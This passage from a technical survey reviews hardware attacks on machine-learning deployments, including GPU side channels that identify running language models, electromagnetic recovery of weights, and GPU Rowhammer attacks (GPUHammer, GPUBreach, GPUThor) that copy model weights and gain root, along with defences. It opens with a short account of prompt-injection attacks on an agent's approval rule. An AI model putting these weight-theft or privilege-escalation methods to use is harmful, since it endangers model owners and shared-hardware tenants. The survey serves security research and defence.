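The researchers had more success when they moved the approval rule out of the model. The model proposed actions the same way under either setting, and a separate program decided whether to ask the user. The attacker's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 37.5%, counting cases with no answer as errors. In the experiment, the researchers told this program what kind of action each task involved and whether the user had approved it. A real agent would have to determine both reliably for every tool it used, even when an attacker had written some of the text it was reading.

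## Recovering a model's architecture and weights from hardware signals

A program in one hardware partition of a GPU has identified which of 20 small language models was running in another partition. Researchers using a probe placed against a chip have recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny neural network. None of the results described here comes close to copying a large language model. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example has about 240 million times as many weights as the 288-weight layer.

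### Identity, architecture and weights

Descriptions of these attacks often say that an attacker "extracted" a model without making clear whether they identified a known model, recovered the architecture of an unknown one, or obtained the weights.

An attacker can identify a model by comparing a signal with signals recorded from known models. Nazaraliyev and colleagues give several reasons to do this. The attacker can choose inputs known to defeat that model. If the model was fine-tuned for a particular field, that field suggests what the service is for. If a service sends different questions to different models, knowing which model was used reveals something about the user's prompt. But identifying a model is little help to someone who wants to steal one, since anyone can download a public model.

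A model's architecture is its design, including the number of layers, their types and sizes, and how they connect. A competitor who learned it could skip some expensive experiments, but would still have to pay for the training. Knowing the architecture also helps an attacker recover the weights, because the methods for doing so usually assume the architecture is known.

The weights are by far the most valuable part of a model. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that training models such as GPT-4 costs over $100 million. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost, can study the model privately to find inputs that fool it, and may be able to recover some of its training data.

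*Cache Telepathy* (2018) describes recovering the sizes of matrices, not the numbers in them. Mohammadi and colleagues nevertheless write that attacks such as Cache Telepathy recovered the "architecture and parameters" of neural networks. The confusion may come from the word "parameters", which usually means weights but can also refer to hyperparameters, the settings a designer chooses, such as layer sizes.

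### How layer sizes show up in shared hardware

Two programs contend for a resource when both need it at once and one has to wait. A spy program can detect this contention from delays in a small task of its own, as PolicySniff did.

Most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes about 2mkn arithmetic operations, so a larger layer generally keeps the hardware busy for longer. The length of each busy period therefore gives an attacker a clue to the layer's size. Different types of layer also use memory and arithmetic in different proportions, which helps the attacker tell them apart.

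Cache Telepathy used the CPU's cache to get more exact sizes. Mathematical libraries multiply large matrices in blocks that fit into the cache and run the same few functions for each block. The attacker used Prime+Probe to detect when the victim ran two of these functions. Counting the repetitions and multiplying by the block size gives the dimensions of the matrix. The attacker did not need to share a core with the victim because the attack used the last-level cache, which several cores share.

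The researchers tested the method on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two image-recognition networks, and used the matrix sizes to narrow down the possible architectures. The signal did not reveal the weights because the library runs the same steps whatever numbers the matrices contain.

Leaky DNN, published in 2020, applied a similar idea to GPUs. When programs take turns on a GPU, which is called time-slicing, switching between them causes small delays. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attack used these delays to work out the victim's architecture and layer dimensions. The attack depends on time-slicing, so it would not work against a model that has a GPU to itself.

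### Traffic between GPUs

A model that runs on several GPUs may share the links between them with other programs. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *NVBleed*, found two ways to spy on NVLink traffic. A program can time its own transfers, which slow down when the victim is using the same link. It can also read performance counters that NVIDIA provides for tuning software, some of which add up all the traffic on the link rather than just the program's own.

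The attacker could tell which of 18 applications, including deep learning models and physics simulations, the victim was running on a different GPU in the same machine. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was about 97.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also found a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud. Each machine had its own GPUs, but an unused NVLink connection still joined them. The researchers used the leak to identify which 3D character a victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. They did not use it to identify machine learning models.

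NVIDIA had already released a driver update that lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. On Google Cloud, the attacker bypassed this restriction by installing an older driver in their own virtual machine, which worked regardless of the victim's driver version. An effective restriction would have to apply at a level that customers cannot change.

The experiments used P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old. Timing attacks are probably harder on newer machines because a spy must fill much of a link's capacity to detect other users' traffic. Nazaraliyev and colleagues make this point about the GH200, whose CPU and GPU exchange data at up to 900 GB/s. Higher capacity would not stop a spy who can read the counters.

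### Identifying a language model from another partition

PAGE404, an attack by Nazaraliyev and colleagues on the GH200, identified language models across MIG partitions. The spy repeatedly reads one of its own pages in CPU memory until the GH200's counters prompt the driver to move the page to GPU memory. It then counts how many more reads it can make before the page moves.

The move takes 20 to 30 reads on an idle machine, and longer if the driver is busy allocating memory or starting a program for another tenant. The spy collected about 120,000 readings in 48 seconds by repeating the test on fresh pages.

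The researchers made 100 recordings for each of 20 language models and trained a program to identify the model from a recording. It was right about 94% of the time, while random guessing would be right 5% of the time. When they trained a version on recordings from CloudLab, a research facility, and tested it on a machine with a different driver version at Lambda, a commercial cloud, accuracy fell to 72%. An attacker can therefore prepare on one provider's machine and attack another's, though less reliably.

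The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. None of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters, and the model to be identified was always on the list of candidates. Some models were very different from one another, such as a translation model and a chat model. In the test across providers, the program relied on the burst of activity when a model loads. A production server may load a model once and run it for weeks, so an attacker who arrived later would probably miss the most informative activity.

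PAGE404 also identified language models without relying on the shared hardware counters. It used delays in the shared driver, which are a software design problem by the test used earlier. With the counters alone, it distinguished 10 small GPU programs with about 94% accuracy, but only after the programs had been changed to keep their data in memory that the counters track. The counters would reveal little about a model that fits entirely in GPU memory.

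These results support NVIDIA's description of the leakage as coarse-grained. Nazaraliyev and colleagues think a more precise version could estimate, to within 5%, how often a victim read a region of memory. Even then, the attacker would learn how much data the victim read but not its contents.

### How a chip's emissions reveal a weight

Physical attacks can recover the weights themselves. A chip uses more energy when more of its stored bits change, and the changing current produces electromagnetic emissions. An attacker can record these with a probe or antenna, or measure the chip's power consumption directly. The standard method of analysis comes from attacks on encryption keys:

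1. The attacker runs many known inputs through the model and records a trace of each, showing how the signal changes over time.
2. The attacker lists every possible value of one weight. An 8-bit weight has 256.
3. For each possible value and each input, the attacker calculates how many bits should change at a particular step of the multiplication.
4. The attacker compares these predictions with the recorded signals. The value whose predictions correlate best is probably the right one.
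5. The attacker moves on to the next weight, using the ones already recovered.

Suppose the running total before the step is sᵢ and the input is xᵢ. For a guessed weight w, the prediction is the number of bits that differ between sᵢ and sᵢ + wxᵢ. The attacker chooses the w whose predictions correlate most strongly with the measurements across all inputs.

One trace reveals almost nothing because the chip performs many other operations at the same time. Their effects are mostly unrelated to the guess, so they average out over many traces. Detecting a correlation half as strong takes about four times as many traces, so the number needed rises quickly if the chip is noisier or measured from farther away.

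### Attacks on small devices

Until recently, attacks on GPUs had recovered only a model's architecture. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered weights from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for products such as cameras and robots. They assumed the attacker knew the model's architecture, could place a probe on the device, and had an identical device to practise on.

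Collecting traces took ten days on the Jetson Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took five to six minutes to calculate, though an attacker could calculate many in parallel. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access. That advice is of little use to a company that sells its model inside a camera, since the buyer may be the attacker.

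*No TPU Left Behind* (2025), a paper on protecting Google's Edge TPU accelerators, cites TPUXtract, a 2025 attack on them by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues. TPUXtract extracts hyperparameters, so it helps an attacker recover a model's architecture but not its trained weights. The accelerators it targets are also small. According to *GPTPU* (2021), an Edge TPU uses about 2 watts and has 8 MB of memory, enough for at most about 8 million 8-bit weights.

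*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that modern NVIDIA GPUs use for matrix multiplication. Tensor Cores do many calculations at once, which makes each one harder to isolate. But the GPU also multiplies the same weight by several inputs simultaneously, so the researchers predicted the combined energy use of these multiplications. They could improve the results further by combining signals from different moments when the GPU used the same weight.

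On an Orin Nano, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network. Recovering a weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 traces, compared with millions for BarraCUDA. In one case, combining three signals reduced this to about 10,000. They simplified the task by setting three out of every four relevant inputs to zero, so that only one unknown weight affected the result.

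### The test from a metre away

The *Kraken* experiments also included an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers recorded the card's emissions without opening or modifying it, using an antenna and a software-defined radio tuned to the GPU's clock frequency of 2,565 MHz. In one test, they placed the antenna 100 cm away, behind glass.

They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs, or 2 million in total. They then tried to recover one weight from each of three matrices in the model's first layer. Each weight had 5,106 plausible values. The table compares this test with the earlier ones.

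| Test | Position | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*, Jetson boards | Probe at the chip | Millions | Recovered weights from small image networks |
| *Kraken*, Orin Nano | Probe at the chip | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 per weight | Recovered all 288 weights in one layer |
| *Kraken*, RTX 4090 | Antenna 100 cm away, behind glass | 2 million | Right value ranked 1st, 5th and 12th out of 5,106 |

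These rankings are far better than chance, so the emissions carried information about the weights. However, the GPU adds up eight products before it stores the result, and the attack depended on the very generous assumption that the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights.

Without this knowledge, the attacker would also have to guess the combined effect of the other seven weights, which could multiply the number of guesses by about 4.3 billion. The attacker would also have to keep that combined effect constant while varying the input to the target weight. Someone typing prompts cannot do this, because the model converts each token into a fixed set of numbers. Horvath and colleagues suggest that advanced techniques such as laser attacks might make it possible, but these would require access to the chip. They say the distant attack is not yet practical.

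Less detailed information was much easier to obtain. The signal clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated, and larger batches took visibly longer.

### Stealing an adapter instead of a whole model

Horvath and colleagues argue that an attacker may not need to recover all of a model's weights. Many companies adapt an open model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For an original d × k matrix W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. The attacker can download W and needs to recover only B and A.

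For a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix and r = 8, the adapter has 32,768 weights, less than 1% of the original matrix's 4.2 million. Applying such adapters to two of the matrices in each layer of Llama 3.2 1B would add about 850,000 weights. At BarraCUDA's speed of five minutes per weight, the calculations to recover them would take about eight years on one machine, or three days on 1,000 machines.

That makes adapters the most plausible target for this kind of theft, especially on devices that customers can open. But this is an inference, since the experiments recovered weights from image networks and tested original language model weights, not adapters. A developer can also merge the adapter into the original matrices before deployment. This may slightly change every weight in those matrices, and the attacker can no longer measure the small adapter separately.

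### The gap between these attacks and a frontier model

Recovering a 70-billion-parameter model at five minutes per weight would take about 665,000 years of computing. The work can run in parallel, and *Kraken* needed far fewer traces, so this obstacle is smaller than it looks. If the calculations became 100 times faster, 10,000 machines could finish in about eight months. A state might be able to afford that, but it would first have to obtain suitable measurements.

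Those measurements are difficult on a data-centre GPU. The Jetson Nano has one block of cores and the Orin Nano has eight, while an H100 has more than 100. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker would need to probe more blocks for larger models. The weights of very large models also span several GPUs.

The attacker also needs to know the inputs. Batching mixes in other users' requests, whose effects the attacker cannot predict. After the first layer, each layer's inputs depend on the weights of all earlier layers, so the attacker would have to recover the layers in order, and mistakes in early layers could make the predictions for later ones wrong.

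Even an antenna that can pick up a GPU's signals from one metre away would still have to be inside the data centre, where metal cases would weaken the signal and neighbouring GPUs might emit at similar frequencies. Placing a probe directly over the chip may require removing its heatsink, which could make the GPU overheat and shut down.

Someone with that much access has faster ways to steal weights. Jain and colleagues describe Hermes, an attack that reconstructs a model from data intercepted on the PCIe bus. Another attack, TunnelS, uses a modified driver on a different host to read GPU memory through unused PCIe capacity. Jain and colleagues estimate that an attacker could copy 48 GB in about 45 seconds. At that rate, copying a 140 GB model would take just over two minutes.

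These attacks and GPUBreach, which uses Rowhammer, read the data directly instead of inferring it from a side channel. Operators of large models therefore have more reason to protect buses and memory first. Emissions matter more if encryption and access controls block the direct routes, or if the attacker owns the device running the model.

### Partitions, shielding and noise

NVIDIA could stop tenants from sharing the counters that PAGE404 exploits by giving each MIG partition its own group of counters in a future design. Separate drivers for each tenant would help with the delays, but the NVIDIA virtual GPU software that provides them does not support the GH200's Arm processor. These drivers would also still depend on a shared manager, which might leak in the same way. Researchers have found other leaks between MIG partitions, including through a shared cache for address translations, so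 fixing the counters would not make partitions as isolated as separate GPUs.

Where sharing is unavoidable, providers can make spying less precise. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting access to performance counters and giving programs less accurate clocks. Neither measure removes the contention, and an attacker may be able to make up for a less accurate clock by taking more measurements.

Horvath and colleagues say that metal shielding would stop the attack that reads emissions from a distance, but is less effective against someone who can open the device. For attacks at the chip, they recommend shuffling the order of calculations or masking. Masking splits each sensitive value into random parts, so that the signal from any one part does not reveal the weight. Attackers can sometimes defeat it by combining signals from several parts, though they need more traces. Masking also adds work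 to each multiplication, which is a large overhead for chips that do little else.

### Hiding the layout of the weights

CloakLM, which Jain and colleagues published in June 2026, is designed for attackers who can already copy data from GPU memory or the PCIe bus. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in order and in large continuous regions, so a thief can easily work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM removes this order in three ways:

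- It fills the PCIe bus with harmless traffic to slow down copying.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters the weights among 2 MB pages of GPU memory, and can move them again while the model is running.

The GPU's page table tracks the pages, so the model still works normally. Rearranging the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on response times if done rarely enough. The extra bus traffic slowed loading by about 9 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters.

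In the researchers' tests on ordinary serving software, an attacker with a copy of the memory could reconstruct up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With CloakLM, the same method could not reconstruct even 64 MB in that time. In a simulation of the bus attack, random loading order reduced the accuracy of a stolen two-way classifier from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

The bus traffic is weak protection by itself. It increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to just over eight minutes, so copying a 140 GB model would still take less than half an hour. Scattering the pages is more useful, since even 64 MB fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways.

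But a thief can study a stolen copy for months rather than eight hours, and does not have to try every arrangement. Pages from the same matrix may have recognisable patterns. The defence is probably weakest for a fine-tuned version of an open model. Each page holds about a million 16-bit weights, most of them close to the published ones, so the thief could put the pages back in order by comparing them with the public model.

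Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft more expensive, not impossible. CloakLM does not protect against an attacker who controls the host and can read the page table. It also does not address timing attacks or emissions, so it would not stop a neighbour from identifying the model or a probe from measuring its calculations.

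## Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory

A program with no special privileges can corrupt other programs' data on several of NVIDIA's workstation GPUs. On one of these cards, researchers used this corruption to take over the whole computer, even with ECC on. Researchers have not flipped bits in the HBM of a data-centre accelerator, so the danger to the largest models is much less certain.

### How activating one row changes another

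Each time the memory controller activates a row of DRAM, cells in nearby rows lose a little charge. The next refresh normally restores it, but if a program makes the controller activate one row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Researchers call the repeatedly activated row the aggressor and the row that loses charge the victim.

The attacker never writes to the victim row and needs no permission to access it. Page tables control which addresses a program can reach, but not which rows are next to each other on the chip.

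*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) measured how many activations known weak cells could withstand on four NVIDIA cards. The weakest cell on each card flipped after 12,300 to 15,800 activations. The controller must wait about 45 nanoseconds between activations in the same bank, so a program could in theory reach 15,800 in about 0.7 milliseconds, well within a refresh period of up to 32 milliseconds.

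GPUs make hammering harder in other ways. Their caches serve repeated reads without activating any row, and reads that do reach DRAM take about four times as long as on a CPU. NVIDIA also does not disclose which addresses share a bank. For *GPUHammer*, the first attack of this kind on a discrete graphics card, Lin and colleagues worked this out from timing, because switching between two rows in the same bank causes a delay. They then bypassed the caches and spread the reads over many threads. The final version came close to the theoretical maximum of 500,000 activations per refresh period, compared with about 100,000 for a simple version modelled on CPU attacks.

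### Why decoys defeat the memory's own defence

An attacker needs so many activations because memory chips have a defence called target row refresh (TRR). The chip keeps a short list of rows that programs activate often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before they lose too much charge.

In the GDDR6 memory of NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a 48 GB workstation card, the list of rows whose neighbours the chip will refresh holds about 16 entries. An attacker can therefore push the aggressor row off the list by activating many other rows, called decoys, along with it. The chip then refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead of the victim row, which keeps losing charge.

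GPUHammer activated up to 24 rows in turn, one aggressor and 23 decoys. It also synchronized the activations with the memory's refresh commands so that the defence failed the same way each time, but nearly all the activations went to decoys. The memory controller sends a refresh command, which covers some of the rows, at least every 1.9 microseconds. The aggressor received only one activation between commands, or about 17,000 over a full refresh period. That is barely more than the weakest cells can withstand, which probably explains why the attack flipped so few bits.

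### From damaged weights to page tables

GPUHammer flipped eight bits across four memory banks of an A6000 GPU. Lin and colleagues used these flips to attack five image-recognition models, including AlexNet and ResNet50. A single flip reduced a model's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, because changing the right bit can make one weight enormous.

The attack required ECC to be off and the attacker and victim to share a GPU, for instance through time-slicing. The attacker first searched its own memory for weak cells and then had to get the victim's weights placed on them. The attack could damage the model but not read it.

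In 2026, three research teams made Rowhammer attacks on GPUs far more powerful by targeting page tables, which NVIDIA's GPUs keep in GPU memory. If a bit flip makes one of the attacker's page table entries point to another page table, the attacker's program can edit that table like ordinary data. The program can then write any address into the table and use it to read or write all of the GPU's memory.

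*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge. GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page tables, while GeForge corrupts the directory one level above, whose entries point to page tables. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on the A6000.

Both attacks also reached the CPU's memory. Each page table entry on these GPUs has a field for whether the address is in GPU or CPU memory, which an attacker who can edit the entry can change. The IOMMU would normally block the access, so both attacks need it to be off. According to Lin and colleagues, that is a common default on Ubuntu.

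The third attack, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), works with the IOMMU on. The researchers first had to get a page table next to rows they could hammer. NVIDIA's driver puts page tables in 2 MB blocks, and the first block is far from ordinary data. When it fills up, the driver takes the next block from the same pool of memory that programs use. Filling a block would normally require about 256 GB of data, more than even a recent data-centre GPU can hold. The researchers reduced this to 1 GB with a feature that lets the CPU and GPU share memory. They could also tell from delays when the driver was creating a new block, which let them steer it onto a weak cell.

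Hammering produced 34 bit flips in six banks, nine of them in a useful position. A flip changed the address in the page table entry by 16 MB to 32 GB, depending on its position. The attacker repeated the hammering until the new address pointed to memory it owned, then made the driver put a second page table there. Finding each usable flip took about three hours, and the rest of the attack took 17 seconds on average.

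### What an attacker can do with all of GPU memory

To test whether GPUBreach could steal a model, Lin and colleagues ran language models with about 7 billion parameters on the same GPU as the attacking program. The program copied roughly 16 GB of weights in about a minute and a half, or around 180 MB per second. That is some 10,000 times as fast as the fastest of the speculative-execution leaks.

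The researchers used the copy only to identify the model. They compared simple statistics for each layer, such as the average weight, with those of four public models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. This correctly matched fine-tuned versions to their original family. The researchers did not rebuild a working model from the copy, leaving that to others. A thief would already have all the weights but would still need to put them in order, which CloakLM tries to make harder.

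An attacker can also change the program that uses the weights. Much machine learning software relies on cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the library's code sits in GPU memory during use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues looked for a single branch instruction in cuBLAS whose removal would ruin a model without crashing it. They found none in 1,000 random picks, but a systematic search through 5,436 branches found one in under two hours.

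With that branch disabled, the accuracy of five image models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, the same as random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Running time changed by less than 7%. The researchers call the attack stealthy because it leaves the weights intact and users cannot normally inspect code on the GPU, though an operator would soon notice a model that was almost always wrong. A change that affected only some inputs would be harder to notice, but the researchers did not demonstrate one.

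The third target was a private encryption key, which NVIDIA's cuPQC library keeps in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Copying the entire memory takes more than 10 seconds, so the attacker worked out in advance where the key was likely to appear and watched only those locations. The attack recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 attempts. Keys that stay in memory longer should be much easier to steal.

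The conference's reviewers called the attacks on models and keys "not particularly impactful", since anyone who can read and write all of GPU memory can obviously do both. The copying speed is still useful for a model owner to know, because another tenant with this access could take a small model in minutes.

### Taking over the computer with the IOMMU on

Even with the IOMMU on, a GPU can reach the parts of CPU memory that the driver has set aside for it, mostly for exchanging messages. GPUBreach showed that an attacker can use this access to take full control of the computer. NVIDIA's driver reads lengths and positions from these messages, and Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where it uses them without checking that they are valid. A false length made the driver copy too much data and overwrite its own records, which let the attacker change a 4-byte value almost anywhere in the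 kernel's memory. The attacker then gained root access by changing the value that identifies its user account.

The attacker needs certain kernel addresses, which the researchers assumed had come from a separate side channel. They confirmed that this last stage worked on a range of driver versions. They also tried it on two other GPUs, but simulated the bit flips because they could not produce real ones.

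The last stage exploits a software flaw by the test used earlier for hardware flaws, because a driver that checked every value would stop it. But fixing the driver would protect only the CPU side, and the attacker would still control everything in GPU memory, including other tenants' models.

Saileshwar was discussing GPUHammer when he said that cloud operators are most at risk. The GPUBreach paper, which he also co-wrote, argues that these attacks threaten all GPU users, because a malicious program can gain root access even when no other tenant is using the machine. On a personal computer, root access may give an attacker little more, since such a program can often read the owner's files already. It matters more when an operator lets people use a GPU without trusting them with control of the machine, as on a university server or in a cluster of containers.

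### How GPUThor produced many more flips

With so few flips per bank, an attacker might hammer for most of a day before finding one in a useful position. GPUThor removed this limitation by activating the aggressor much more often than each decoy. Attackers had done this on CPUs since 2022, but two obstacles hindered it on GPUs.

The first was that GPUs merge requests. If threads in the same group of 32 request data from the same row, the memory controller combines the requests into one activation, so the extra reads achieve nothing. Lin and colleagues suspect that this happened in GeForge, which was designed to hammer the aggressor harder but produced hardly more flips per bank than GPUHammer. They avoided the problem by spreading the reads over different groups of threads and different parts of the row.

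The other obstacle was not knowing when TRR acts. The researchers took a bit they knew they could flip and hammered it with repeating patterns of various lengths. Most of the lengths that worked, measured in gaps between refresh commands, were divisors of 72. This suggests that TRR acts about once every 72 refresh commands. Earlier attacks had assumed that it acted on every one. TRR therefore doesn't affect the aggressor for most of that interval. GPUThor uses longer patterns that concentrate on the aggressor and end with decoys. These patterns activate the aggressor about 110,000 times per refresh period, more than six times as often as before.

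The table gives the flips per gigabyte that each team found with ECC off.

| Attack | GPU | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

When Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor and GPUHammer on the same cards for the same time, GPUThor caused 143 times as many flips on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. The figure in their paper's summary, up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier attacks, compares GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000. Their figures per gigabyte are projections, because they hammered only four banks on each card and an A6000 has several hundred.

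Even with the smaller ratios, a tenant who shares a GPU only briefly would have time to carry out the page table attack. With GPUHammer's method, the attack took about 22 hours on the A6000, almost all of it spent preparing and looking for a usable flip. GPUThor reduced the total to 1.1 minutes, and the attack took no more than 1.2 minutes on any of the four cards.

### One, two and three flips under ECC

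NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main protection against Rowhammer. ECC was enough against the earlier attacks because their bit flips were so sparse that each was usually the only one in its memory word.

NVIDIA has not disclosed how its ECC works. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they saw that the GPU stores one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data. Each 16-byte word could hold eight 16-bit weights, or one page table entry for a 2 MB block of memory.

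The check bits depend on the data, so only some combinations of data and check bits are valid. In a code that corrects one flip and detects two, any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. What happens to a damaged word depends on how far it has moved from the original:

- After one flip, the word is one bit away from the original and at least three away from every other valid combination. The hardware changes the bit back and the program continues.
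- After two flips, the word may be two bits away from the original and also two bits away from another valid combination. The hardware can tell that the word is wrong but not how to repair it, so it reports an uncorrectable error.
- After three flips, the word may be only one bit away from a different valid combination. The hardware treats this as a single flip, changes a fourth bit, and returns the wrong data as if it had repaired it. This is silent data corruption.

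Eight check bits can guarantee this separation for at most 120 bits of data, but 16 bytes contain 128. NVIDIA's scheme must therefore either differ from the layout the researchers inferred or miss some double flips.

With ECC off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within single 16-byte words, across 16 banks on the four cards. Both triple flips and 306 of the double flips occurred on the A5000. Lin and colleagues rented that card from a cloud provider that did not let them turn ECC on, so they could test ECC only on their own A6000.

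### What GPUThor achieved with ECC on

On the A6000 with ECC on, GPUThor caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one case of silent corruption in four banks. Hammering each bank took about a day, so an uncorrectable error occurred roughly once an hour. Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU, which then needs a reset.

An attacker could use this to keep a GPU out of service. Lin and colleagues calculate that availability would fall by 22.7%, or about five and a half hours a day. They derived this figure from their own error rate and another study's estimate that a data-centre machine takes 0.3 hours to recover, and did not measure the loss itself. The attacker would also need to get back onto the machine after every reset, and an operator might notice that the crashes kept happening on machines used by the same customer.

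The GPU is supposed to recover by replacing the damaged row with a spare. But each bank has only eight spares, and after the ninth uncorrectable error in a bank the card reports itself as defective. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours. The researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use Rowhammer to claim a replacement under warranty.

Taking over the computer is harder with ECC on, and the method depends on the number of flips. A triple flip is more useful to an attacker because it doesn't cause a crash. The one case of silent corruption on the A6000 was positioned where it could alter a page table entry. Lin and colleagues could then follow GPUBreach's method to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

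Double flips are much more common, and 26 of the 94 uncorrectable errors were in suitable positions. Detecting the error does not stop the attack immediately, because the GPU keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver shuts everything down. The attacker's program can use the corrupted page table during that time, which is too short for the method that gets past the IOMMU. If the IOMMU is off, however, the attacker can change its own account to root in CPU memory in under a millisecond, and it keeps this access after the GPU has crashed.

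In both cases the attacker must first find bits that flip together in one word, without setting off the errors that would retire the row. This search took about four days on the A6000, and the attack then took less than two minutes. The researchers assumed the attacker was the GPU's only user, which makes it easier to predict where data will be in memory.

ECC lengthened the attack on the A6000 from about a minute to four days, so the paper's conclusion that attackers can easily bypass ECC is too strong. When the IOMMU was also on, the attack could succeed only with a type of error that appeared just once in four banks. Turning on both is much safer than turning on neither, but does not guarantee protection against an attacker with days of access.

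### Which GPUs are affected

GPUThor caused bit flips on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, all NVIDIA Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory. It found none on an RTX 4090, which uses the related GDDR6X memory, or on several newer GDDR6 cards, including the L4 and L40. It also found none on an A30, the only card in the test with HBM.

The paper's appendix lists two GPUs with no bit flips, the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080, although the paper describes the attack as working on every Ampere card with GDDR6 that the researchers tested. Both GPUs come from the same chip families as the vulnerable cards, so the maker or batch of the memory may matter as much as the GPU's generation. The researchers confirmed that their A6000 used Samsung memory but could not identify the memory in the rented cards.

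These negative results are weaker evidence than the positive ones because Lin and colleagues tested only 1 GB of memory on each additional card, using patterns developed for the A-series. The researchers suggest that the other cards may have a different version of TRR that takes more sophisticated patterns to bypass, or may not be vulnerable at all.

HBM is also vulnerable in principle. According to the *GPUHammer* paper by Lin and colleagues, researchers using special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 with around 20,000 activations. That is not much more than GDDR6 needs. However, nobody in these studies flipped bits in HBM from a program running on a GPU. HBM3, used in newer accelerators, and GDDR7 have error correction inside the memory chips. On CPUs, attackers have defeated similar correction in DDR5, so the correction in HBM3 and GDDR7 may only make flips rarer.

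For now, the practical threat is mainly to small models on workstations and on rented cards of the affected types. A company that serves a large model from its own HBM accelerators is less exposed to these attacks. Hardware partitions such as MIG might protect tenants who share a GPU, but GPUBreach lists the effect of MIG on its attack as unknown.

### NVIDIA's notices and the cost of ECC

NVIDIA learned of GPUHammer in January 2025 and published a security notice recommending ECC that July. Lin and colleagues read the notice as indicating that GPUs from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected, which is far more cards than these studies have found bit flips on. NVIDIA learned of GPUBreach in November 2025 and said it might update the notice. Google paid the GPUBreach researchers a $600 bug bounty.

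The GPUThor team informed NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and AWS on 29 April 2026. NVIDIA asked the team to keep the findings private until 25 August, when it planned to publish another notice. The team is due to present the paper at a conference that opens in The Hague on 15 November, and says it will publish its code. GPUBreach's code, which GPUThor's experiments reused, is already public. Once GPUThor's code is public too, repeating the attack on the same type of card will take much less expertise than discovering it did.

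GDDR cards store ECC check bits in ordinary memory, so turning ECC on takes up 6.25% of the capacity, or 3 GB on an A6000, in addition to the slowdown of up to 10% mentioned earlier. *GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, mentions two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Customers of such a provider would have no protection unless they knew to ask for it, and might not be able to turn ECC on.

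The earlier attacks gave people who had a GPU to themselves little reason to accept this drawback. The root attacks give them more reason, at least on machines that run code from people the owner doesn't fully trust.

### Stronger defences

Operators can watch for a burst of corrected errors, which is a sign of hammering when ECC is on. The GPU keeps a count of these errors that any user can read, so an attacker can also use it to find weak cells. The count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Silent corruption does not cause the GPU to retire a row, so an operator who looks only for retired rows would miss the most dangerous flips.

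NVIDIA could block much of GPUBreach with software changes that would work on existing cards. The driver could keep page tables permanently away from ordinary data, so that no program controlled a row next to one. It could also place page tables at random, or check every value the GPU sends before using it. Keeping page tables apart would not protect the weights, so an attacker could still ruin a model as GPUHammer did.

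Server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so one tenant's hammering need not crash other tenants' work. Lin and colleagues warn that this would not help against triple flips, because the hardware doesn't detect them as uncorrectable.

Stronger error correction would catch more of these cases. Chipkill, a server memory method that can survive the failure of an entire chip, would make multiple flips less dangerous but would probably use more memory and bandwidth than the present ECC. Another option is to attach a cryptographic check value to each page table entry. An attacker who flipped bits at random could not produce a matching value, however many bits changed.

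The most thorough remedy is to prevent the flips. Memory makers have standardised a method called per-row activation counting, in which the memory counts how often each row is activated and refreshes neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Decoy rows would not defeat it because every row has its own counter, so there is no short list to overflow. But researchers have mostly studied such defences on CPUs, and their effect on GPU speed and memory use is still unknown. Owners of existing cards cannot add them, so they have to rely on ECC, the IOMMU and limits on who may run code on the GPU.

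## What flipped bits and faulty chips do to a model

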